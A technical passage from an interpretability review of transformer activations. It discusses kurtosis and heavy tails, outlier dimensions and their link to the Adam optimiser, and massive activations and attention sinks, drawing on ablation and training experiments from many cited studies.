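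$D$ is an effective number of directions. With 768 coordinates and $\alpha = 1$, $D$ is about 32 and the excess is 0.19. If $\alpha$ increases to 1.5, $D$ falls to about 5.4 and the excess rises to 1.1, close to the logistic value. A steep spectrum and a logistic-looking histogram may therefore be evidence of the same property.

The spectrum can't show that features are sparse, because a Gaussian distribution can have any covariance matrix. It is also weak evidence of learned structure. Conjecture found a clear power law in the covariance of the tokens in the training text, and guessed that the network's spectrum follows that of its data. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar result for token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first block. Under its assumptions, their covariance eigenvalues inherit the power law of token frequencies. *Power-Law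 Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette and Xiao, 2026) shows that a power law can also persist through untrained weights. When Gaussian data with a power-law spectrum passes through random weights and then a polynomial nonlinearity, the output keeps the same exponent over a broad range of ranks, up to logarithmic factors.

Exponents from different studies are also hard to compare. *Spectral Lens* (2026) fits $\alpha$ only over a chosen band of ranks and moves the band for larger models, on the grounds that a fixed band would cover directions that a large model has already learned.

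### Transformers without residual connections

If heavy tails reflected the sparse structure of language, we would expect any competent language model to have them. We can check this with *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, which compares ordinary transformers with versions in which each block's output replaces the running vector instead of being added to it. The models had 194 million parameters and 24 layers, and were trained on about 13 billion tokens. The last two rows below show a matched pair with the same initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and data.

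| Architecture | Optimiser and initialisation | Mean excess kurtosis, step 12,000 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | AdamW, default | 3,204 | 23,142 |
| Residual | KL Shampoo, default | 56 | 186 |
| Residual | KL Shampoo, orthogonal | 40 | 115 |
| Residual-free | KL Shampoo, orthogonal | 0.02 | 0.01 |

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. KL Shampoo takes account of a weight matrix's rows and columns together. Switching from AdamW to KL Shampoo cut the final kurtosis by a factor of more than 100, and removing the residual connections then cut it by a factor of about 10,000.

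The proposed mechanism is that mixing reduces kurtosis only when a block's output replaces the vector. When the output is added to the vector instead, the old coordinate remains in the sum and contributes its excess kurtosis. The proof assumes independent coordinates, which trained networks don't have, but the matched pair behaves as predicted.

The residual-free model averaged 43.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, against 44.6% to 45.2% for the residual models. This drop is real but small compared with the change in kurtosis. Either the residual-free model uses very different features and does nearly as well, or the histogram mostly measures something other than features. The second seems more likely given how large the kurtosis is. If a share $q$ of values had equal size and the rest were zero, the kurtosis would be $1/q$. At layer 8 of the AdamW model, the excess kurtosis was 73,998, which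 would mean one large value per 96 tokens. A code with a hundred active features on every token would not produce kurtosis that high, but a few enormous entries could.

Kurtosis also varies widely between layers of the same model, so a histogram from one layer doesn't reliably show the shape of the others. In a residual model of about 0.6 billion parameters, built like the open-weight Qwen3 models, the same study measured an excess kurtosis of 192 before attention in layer 3 and 2.3 before attention in layer 26.

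The architecture might produce heavy tails before any learning. Conjecture simulated a residual network with random Gaussian weights and got a heavy-tailed distribution, because products of Gaussian values are not Gaussian. However, they compared it with the singular values of trained weight matrices, not with activations. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* notes that a Gaussian vector multiplied by an independent Gaussian matrix follows a generalised Laplace distribution. With 4,096 inputs of equal variance, matching the hidden dimension of Llama-3-8B, the excess kurtosis of that distribution is only 6/4,096, or 0.0015. The kurtosis of the residual models in the table above grew during training, so learning must be part of the explanation.

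### Near-zero neurons

Sparsity inside an MLP block is easier to measure when the neurons use ReLU, because ReLU outputs exact zeros that one can count. Most current models use smooth alternatives such as SiLU and GELU, which give many small values but hardly any exact zeros, so the measured sparsity depends on how close to zero a value must be to count as inactive.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) chose the threshold based on the model's performance. On each token, they set the smallest entries of a vector to zero and looked for the largest share they could remove while the model kept 99% of its accuracy. They did this separately for the MLP neurons and for the vectors that enter the MLP.

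| Pretrained model | Neurons per block | Share of neurons removable | Share of input entries removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 54% |

Larger models generally tolerated the removal of more entries, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B reached 84% for neurons. But the last column gives a reason not to read these figures as evidence of a sparse code. The input vectors come from the residual stream, where histograms are roughly Gaussian, yet half of their entries can still be removed in the larger models. In an exactly Gaussian vector, the half of the entries nearest zero contributes only 7% of the squared length, so removing them does little damage.

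Counts of exact zeros can also mislead, because they include dead neurons, which add zeros on every token but carry no information about how selectively the other neurons respond. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU in place of SiLU brought the share of zeros to about 80%, but a large fraction of the neurons had input weights close to zero, which means they were dead.

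Even a perfect count of active neurons would not give the number of active features. A neuron whose input is Gaussian, with no sparse features behind it, will be silent on 84% of tokens if it fires only when the input is more than one standard deviation above its mean. Conversely, if 100 features are active and each has a direction spread over all the neurons, nearly every neuron will be nonzero. The two counts also differ in scale. Removing 74% of the neurons in Gemma 3 27B still leaves about 5,600 active per block on each token.

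*Sliding Networks* (2026) shows how much neuron inputs and residual-stream updates can differ within one small model. It measures kurtosis over the entries of each vector, without pooling texts, positions or blocks. After 4,500 training updates, the inputs to the first block's neurons had excess kurtosis between 29 and 79 in all sixteen vectors measured. The vectors that the same MLP added to the residual stream had excess kurtosis of about −0.04. Each entry of those vectors is a weighted sum over 3,072 neurons, and this mixing removed the heavy tail. The first block was extreme compared with the median of 0.51 for neuron inputs across all blocks.

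### What the shape can settle

A pooled histogram can show that the values don't all come from one Gaussian. It is also directly useful for quantization, which stores values as low-precision integers, because the reason for the large values doesn't matter there. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, using 8-bit weights and activations reduced the AdamW model's accuracy from 44.9% to 36.9%, while the residual-free model lost less than one percentage point.

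Whether heavy tails in an activation histogram are evidence of sparse features depends on their cause, and three changes to the data would help narrow it down. If the tails disappear once each coordinate is standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, they came from differences between coordinates. If they disappear once every token's vector is rescaled to the same length, they came from differences between tokens. If they disappear after a random rotation, they depended on the choice of axes. None of these outcomes would count against sparse features, which can also produce a pooled histogram close to Gaussian.

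## Outlier dimensions and the choice of coordinates

The coordinates that stood out in GPT-2 small are part of a pattern that researchers first described in 2021. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words, and several of its relatives. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates took abnormally large values on up to 95% of tokens. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported similar coordinates in much larger language models, where they interfere with quantization. A few huge values stretch the range that low-precision integers must cover, which leaves few levels for the other values.

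Studies have defined outlier dimensions differently. Kovaleva and colleagues used the weights of layer normalisation (LayerNorm), the last step of each BERT layer, which brings every vector to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, with looser limits for two models. Dettmers at first counted any single value above 6 in magnitude as an outlier. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, require a coordinate's median value over 50,000 contexts to be among the most extreme 1% of all values in its layer. By that standard, they found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layers of eight modern models, which have 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates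 each. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers.

These definitions can disagree. A coordinate that exceeds 6 on one token in a large batch passes Dettmers's test, so his count includes coordinates with extreme values on only a few tokens, and those values may have a different cause. The median test excludes such coordinates because it selects only those that are large on at least half of all inputs, unlike a sparse feature, which is inactive on most inputs.

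### Why no coordinate should stand out

Attention and MLP blocks read from and write to the residual stream through full matrices. Suppose we rotate every activation $x$ to $Rx$, where $R$ is orthogonal. If we also replace each reading matrix $W$ with $WR^\top$ and each writing matrix $V$ with $RV$, every block receives the same input as before, because $WR^\top Rx = Wx$. The model therefore computes the same function in different coordinates. Apart from some details of normalisation, the architecture has no special set of axes.

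We would therefore expect a large feature to point in an arbitrary direction, with roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in each of the $n$ coordinates. At a width of 1,280, this fraction is about 1/36, so a feature would need a strength of more than 700 to put a value of 20 in a typical coordinate.

If feature directions are random, a token's coordinates all look like Gaussian draws with variance $\sum_i a_i^2/n$. The number of active features and their strengths change only that variance, which doesn't affect kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues based their per-token kurtosis test on this reasoning, so its expected value is 3.

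A single outlier can raise the kurtosis far above the Gaussian value of 3. *From Attention to Activation* analyses a model in which one coordinate is large and the rest are standard Gaussian. With 1,280 coordinates and an outlier of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, contributing about 0.56 in magnitude to each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. As the outlier grows, the kurtosis approaches the number of coordinates, so kurtosis values from models of different widths are not directly comparable.

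### The rotation experiments

Elhage and colleagues tested a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. Over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 at least once. Per-token kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible explanation for why the coordinates were special, since it subtracts the mean over coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale. A model trained with a version that does neither, and has a single learned scale for the whole vector, performed as well as the original. Its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

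Another hypothesis is that models put large and small features in different coordinates because floating-point arithmetic loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. Researchers tested this by rotating all the weights of the trained model. The loss stayed close to its original value of about 3.02, changing much less than it does with a different random initialisation. Rounding error in the forward pass therefore doesn't seem to matter.

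Training itself was the remaining possibility. Two more models were trained with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. In the "shared rotation" model, all blocks used the same rotation, so they computed in a common set of coordinates that differed from the residual stream's. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the baseline.

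Kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both the shared-rotation model and the model with independent rotations. After the vectors were rotated into the coordinates where the blocks computed, the shared-rotation model had tails as heavy as the baseline's, while the model with independent rotations had almost no heavy tails. The outliers therefore formed in the coordinates of the weight matrices, and mainly when the layers shared those coordinates.

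The Adam optimiser also works in the coordinates of the weight matrices. For every weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, because dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ leaves only the sign, so the step is along the diagonal. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, Adam's first step is along the original first axis instead. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same step with either set of axes, because its step is proportional to the gradient.

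Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally. They had reached it by elimination, and they allowed for some mechanism that nobody had identified yet.

### Testing the optimiser explanation

In 2024 Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

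*From Attention to Activation* compared more optimisers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. One of them, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the new coordinates, and converts the step back to the original coordinates. The table gives kurtosis (without subtracting 3) and perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

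| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp also rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. The OrthoAdam row is the most informative because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's rescaling and speed and changes only the coordinates in which the rescaling happens.

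Outliers depend on the architecture as well as the optimiser. All five models had a normalisation layer with a single scale, and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 188 when the model used ordinary LayerNorm and 323 when it used the ordinary softmax. Elhage and colleagues had shown that removing LayerNorm's per-coordinate scales doesn't prevent outliers under Adam. The LayerNorm result indicates that keeping those scales can produce outliers even without Adam's usual coordinates.

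The effect also depended on the model family. In a longer-trained GPT-2-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone reduced the average kurtosis on tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2. In a Llama-2-style model, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect (170.0 against 169.5), but combining it with the modified softmax reduced the kurtosis to 6.9.

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) also found that architecture and optimiser both matter. They define kurtosis differently, taking each coordinate's root mean square over tokens and dividing the average fourth power of these values by the square of their average second power. Its minimum is 1, when all coordinates have the same typical size. The table shows their results for a 125-million-parameter model. SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients, and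 the "Outlier Protected" design drops the usual normalisation layers and makes other changes to keep training stable.

| Architecture | AdamW: kurtosis | AdamW: perplexity | SOAP: kurtosis | SOAP: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 15.40 | 5.1 | 14.80 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 14.99 | 16.7 | 14.65 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 14.96 | 1.2 | 14.71 |

SOAP lowered both kurtosis and perplexity in every row. Smaller learning rates also reduced the outliers, as did a larger $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's rescaling. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger $\epsilon$ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower. The Outlier Protected design also kept peak kurtosis under 10, and it matched the standard model's loss over a short run of 6 billion tokens.

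### Pretraining without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests by amount of training data. They used Muon to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed low throughout. Muon is an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. If the averaged gradient has singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon steps along $UV^\top$, which gives every direction in the gradient equal weight regardless of the coordinates.

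Replacing Adam with Muon did not remove the outliers by itself. In runs of 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon when Adam still trained the token embeddings. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced it to 361. Park and colleagues preferred to keep Adam for the embeddings because it was faster, and made two other changes. They gave each normalisation layer a single scale, and they added one learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output layer to spread any outliers over many coordinates. Excess kurtosis was 67 or 703 with only one of these changes, depending on which was used, and 0.04 with both.

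The outlier-free model performed about as well as the Adam model, averaging 41.4 on ten benchmarks against 41.5, with slightly better perplexity (11.2 against 11.4). After a trillion tokens of training, with weights and activations reduced to 4 bits, the outlier-free model scored 35.7 and the Adam model 26.5. *From Attention to Activation* reports a similar result for its own 1.4-billion-parameter model, where average kurtosis for tokens after the first fell from 352 to 3.0 while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

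Changing how a model is scaled may also prevent outliers. In *μnit Scaling* (2025), standard models with 1 to 13 billion parameters all had outliers in the inputs to their transformer blocks, but models trained under the paper's alternative scaling scheme had none. The paper doesn't identify the mechanism.

Changing the optimiser after pretraining seems to do little. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) fine-tuned language models on eight benchmarks, and Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an image model with Muon left large outliers in place. This makes sense if optimisers like Muon and SGD tend neither to align features with the coordinate axes nor to undo an alignment that Adam has already produced. A commenter on Caples and Neuhaus's post made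 the same guess about switching from Adam to SGD.

It is still unclear how Adam creates outliers. Chavan and colleagues traced the largest values inside the MLP blocks of three image models to a few dominant components of the weight matrices. In the fifth layer, the top three components supplied 14% of the largest value's magnitude in CLIP, 89% in SigLIP and 95% in SigLIP2. Training was also least extensive for CLIP and most extensive for SigLIP2. They conclude that long training with AdamW inflates these components. But the models also differ in their training objectives and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

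### What happens when outlier dimensions are removed

We usually can't delete outlier dimensions from a trained model without harming it, which suggests they are more than a by-product of the optimiser. Kovaleva and colleagues set the LayerNorm scale and bias of BERT-base's two outlier coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 numbers. The loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 when they did the same to random pairs of coordinates. Zeroing the outliers in RoBERTa, a closely related model, raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

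The damage depended partly on the task. After fine-tuning, disabling coordinate 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 2.2 on a test of grammatical acceptability. Disabling coordinate 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the model could learn to do the tasks without them. The differences between tasks therefore don't establish that the coordinates hold different information. Two published copies of BERT-base also had their outliers in different positions and with different signs.

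Macocco and colleagues set the last-layer outlier dimensions of their eight models to zero and measured how often each model still predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
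| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This control is weaker than it seems because random coordinates usually hold much smaller values than outlier coordinates, so removing them changes the activation much less.

There is better evidence that the outliers promote common tokens in the first five models in the table. With all but its 36 outlier dimensions set to zero, Pythia 12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 contexts. This promotion hardly depends on context, so the outliers act like a constant term that favours frequent words. When Pythia correctly predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the score of "the", but the other 5,084 coordinates added more to the score of "States". The last three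 models in the table don't fit this account, and an earlier study of BERT found that removing extreme dimensions led to more predictions of frequent words.

### How a by-product can become useful

The ablations show that a direction matters to the model, and the choice of optimiser helps explain why that direction lies along a coordinate axis. Rotating all the weights of a trained model with one important outlier dimension, as Elhage and colleagues did, removes the outlier dimension without changing the function the model computes. The important direction is then spread over all the coordinates, and deleting it would do as much damage as before.

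An identity that He and colleagues derive makes this more precise. Take $T$ tokens, scale the activations so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $c_{jk}$ be the average over tokens of the product of coordinates $j$ and $k$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_{jj}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq k} c_{jk}^2 = \frac{1}{nT^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} (x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2.$$

The first term is their kurtosis. The right-hand side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are to each other, and rotation does not change it. If all vectors have the same length and an average cosine similarity of 0.8, the right-hand side is at least $0.64n$. At least one term on the left must then be large, and the choice of coordinates determines whether it is the kurtosis or the products between different coordinates. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where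 average similarity peaked above 0.8.

Activation vectors that are very similar to each other share a large common component. A component that is almost the same on every token carries little information about the text, but a network can use it as a constant. For example, the output layer can give frequent words positive weights along that direction, which raises their scores on every token. Training adjusts all the weights together, so once Adam has made a coordinate large, later updates can make other weights depend on it.

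Pythia's training history fits this. At step 500 the model had one outlier dimension, and removing it didn't affect accuracy, but the model already predicted words like "the" and "of" too often. Many outliers appeared around steps 3,000 and 4,000. Removing them barely reduced accuracy at first, but by step 64,000 it reduced accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. The model developed its preference for frequent words first, and the outliers took over producing it later. This would also explain how models without outliers perform as well as ordinary ones, since they can presumably implement the same preference another way.

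A more precise test would replace each outlier dimension with its average value instead of zero. If performance drops only slightly, the dimension was mainly a constant, but if the drop is still large, the variation around the average carries information.

### Aligned features and sparse features

Per-token kurtosis tests whether the coordinate axes are special, which has little to do with sparsity. Artificial activations with 1,280 coordinates can illustrate this. Their features have perpendicular directions, and all but one have Gaussian strengths.

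| Features active on each token | Kurtosis, features along the axes | Kurtosis, features in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 1,280 | 256 | 3 |
| All 1,280 | 3 | 3 |
| All 1,280, one of them always at strength 20 | 74 | 3 |

The right-hand column is 3 whether the features are sparse or dense. A high value in the middle column can come from sparse features or from a single feature that is always active. Elhage and colleagues point out that a value of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because dense Gaussian features along the axes also give 3.

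Caples and Neuhaus trained two models that reached the same loss, one with an excess kurtosis above 100 and the other with about 0. If excess kurtosis were a measure of sparse features, the first model would have many and the second would have none. A much simpler explanation is that the models differ in how their features line up with the coordinates.

Dictionary learning is indifferent to that alignment, at least in principle. If we rotate the activations, and rotate an SAE's encoder, decoder and offset to match, then every latent takes the same value as before and the loss is unchanged. The best dictionary has the same L0 and the same reconstruction error whether the activations' per-token kurtosis is 3 or 1,000. (An SAE trained with Adam may not find the same dictionary in both cases, for the reasons above.)

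The size of an outlier dimension matters because squared error gives large values a lot of weight. If a coordinate stays near 20 on every token, the SAE's offset $b_d$ can reproduce it without any latents. If it moves between 15 and 25 depending on the text, the SAE needs latents to reproduce the changes, and some of those latents may be active on most tokens. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with outlier dimensions. Measuring the kurtosis of each direction over tokens would help show whether those features are sparse.

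## Massive activations and attention sinks

Outlier dimensions are large on most tokens, but transformers also produce far larger values, called massive activations, on only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer.

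"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" found at most four massive values among the roughly 40,000 in a layer's activations when LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 4,096 coordinates per token, processed a short text. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive values appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had them. Mixtral-8x7B, a Mistral model, also had them on words such as "and" and "of", with values up to 7,100.

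The same study checked whether these coordinates were outlier dimensions under Dettmers's full criterion, which requires values above 6 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers. LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none held massive activations. In other models, massive activations and outlier dimensions can share a coordinate. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens. They also found outlier dimensions without massive activations in Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

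For outlier dimensions, we had no experiment that replaced each value with its average instead of zero, but Sun, Chen and colleagues ran one on massive activations. They changed the activations once, in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts left perplexity unchanged and accuracy at 68.9%, so the model needs these values but doesn't need them to vary with the text.

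### Attention sinks

In an attention block, each head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of every token so far. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention weight regardless of its meaning.

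Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe attention sinks, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on very long texts. Restricting Llama-2-13B's attention to the latest 1,024 tokens saved memory but raised its perplexity to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their content.

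One explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. The first tokens are the easiest to train as a default because all later tokens can attend to them. Qiu and colleagues note that sink tokens also tend to have small value vectors, so a head that attends to them adds little to the residual stream.

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the tokens that have them, including the first full stop.

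### How a spike forms and disappears

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the connection through Llama and Qwen models. It calls the massive values "spikes". (The two lead authors named Sun are different people.)

The process begins with the first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. Each attention block's output for it is therefore a fixed linear function of its own normalised vector. In early layers this pushes almost any token towards one direction, $s$. When each vocabulary item was put in first position, between 98.4% (Qwen2.5) and 99.9% (Qwen3) of items produced a spike. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can produce spikes in the same way because they attend mainly to themselves in many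 early heads.

An early MLP block then amplifies the token. In these models the block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),$$

where $h$ is the normalised activation, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$ is close to $u$ when $u$ is large and positive. If SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged, each neuron outputs a product of two linear functions of $h$, and each output coordinate is a quadratic function of $h$. In the coordinates that spike, a single direction dominates this function:

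$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, n \cos^2\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $n$ is both the number of coordinates and the squared length of $h$ after normalisation. In LLaMA2-7B, where $n$ is 4,096, an input in a random direction gives about $\lambda_k$ on average, while one exactly along $s$ gives $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$. All the spiking coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

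After a block adds the spike, the residual stream carries it forward. Later blocks' outputs are typically two or three orders of magnitude smaller in those coordinates, so they barely change it.

However, every later block first normalises its input, usually with RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to length $\sqrt{n}$ if we ignore learned scales. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's two massive values average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a length of about 2,968. Rescaling it to length 64 reduces these values to 55 and −32, and an entry of 0.2 to 0.004. This removes almost everything that distinguished the token from other spike tokens, so their normalised vectors have cosine similarities close to 1.

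The spike token's input is nearly constant, so its key is too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens align better with this key than with the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token receives a large attention weight regardless of the text. The same token isn't a sink in heads without this alignment.

Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, block 62 of 64 does this, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. The training data for an SAE on a middle layer will therefore include massive activations that are absent from the first and last layers of the same model.

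### Removing spikes and sinks separately

The mechanism links spikes to sinks in trained models, but sinks might also form without spikes. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Their sink ratio is the share of heads that, on average, give more than 30% of their attention to a single position in the first half of a 64-token text.

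| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The baseline normalises each block's input but adds its output to the residual stream unchanged. Sandwich norm also normalises the output, which limits how much one block can add. QKNorm normalises queries and keys instead of the whole attention input. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. In all three cases, the largest activation fell by a factor of 7 to 41, but attention sinks remained common.

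Gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by factors computed from the current token, nearly eliminated sinks. A gated head can reduce its output directly, so it relies less on a default token. When the training loss was computed only at positions far into the text, the sink ratio fell and spikes became ten times larger. This suggests that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

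The result for DynamicTanh is disputed. Qiu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with it, and training was stable only at the lowest of four learning rates. Its final loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for their baseline, so its perplexity was about 29% higher. The 7-billion-parameter models used a learning rate lower than any of those four, which may explain part of the disagreement.

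Capping spikes during training is also risky. When Qiu and colleagues capped the values in the residual stream, a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006, and a cap of 100 made training diverge. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Models seem not to need spikes if the architecture provides another way to serve the same function.

### Other accounts of the mechanism

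The quadratic formula assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested this in six models by comparing the vectors that enter and leave SiLU on the first token. If the assumption held, their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths would both be close to 1. Only LLaMA-2-7B approximately met this condition, with values of 0.97 and 0.81. The values were 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had worked out the amplification in detail for LLaMA-2-7B, and had said that the details vary between models.

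Mao and colleagues propose that a single large coordinate in the MLP block's input is a more general trigger. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which was about 8.8 on the first token of one typical text, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. As the coordinate's value $x$ grows, SiLU passes the neurons whose gate weights on that coordinate have the same sign as $x$ and shuts off the rest. The block's output then approaches $x^2 y^*$, where $y^*$ is a fixed vector, so it still grows quadratically even if most neurons are off. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, nearly all of $y^*$ comes from one neuron, whose output weights are concentrated in the coordinates that spike.

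They tested the trigger by feeding the block random inputs. The output spiked when they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They identified a trigger coordinate in all six models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, setting that coordinate to −7.5 or less on the first token removed the spike and reduced the next layer's attention to that token from 89% to 46%. The remaining 46% may partly reflect short inputs, since even uniform attention would give the first of ten tokens 29% on average.

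*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the normalisation step before the MLP block also contributes to the spike. In the layer of Qwen3-4B where the spike forms, the step's learned scales enlarge the first token much more than other tokens. This is compatible with a single trigger coordinate, because a learned scale can make one coordinate of the block's input large.

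None of this explains why training produces such weights. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients. Let $a_{ts}$ be the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at token $t$. The gradient with respect to the value vector of $s$ is then

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t.$$

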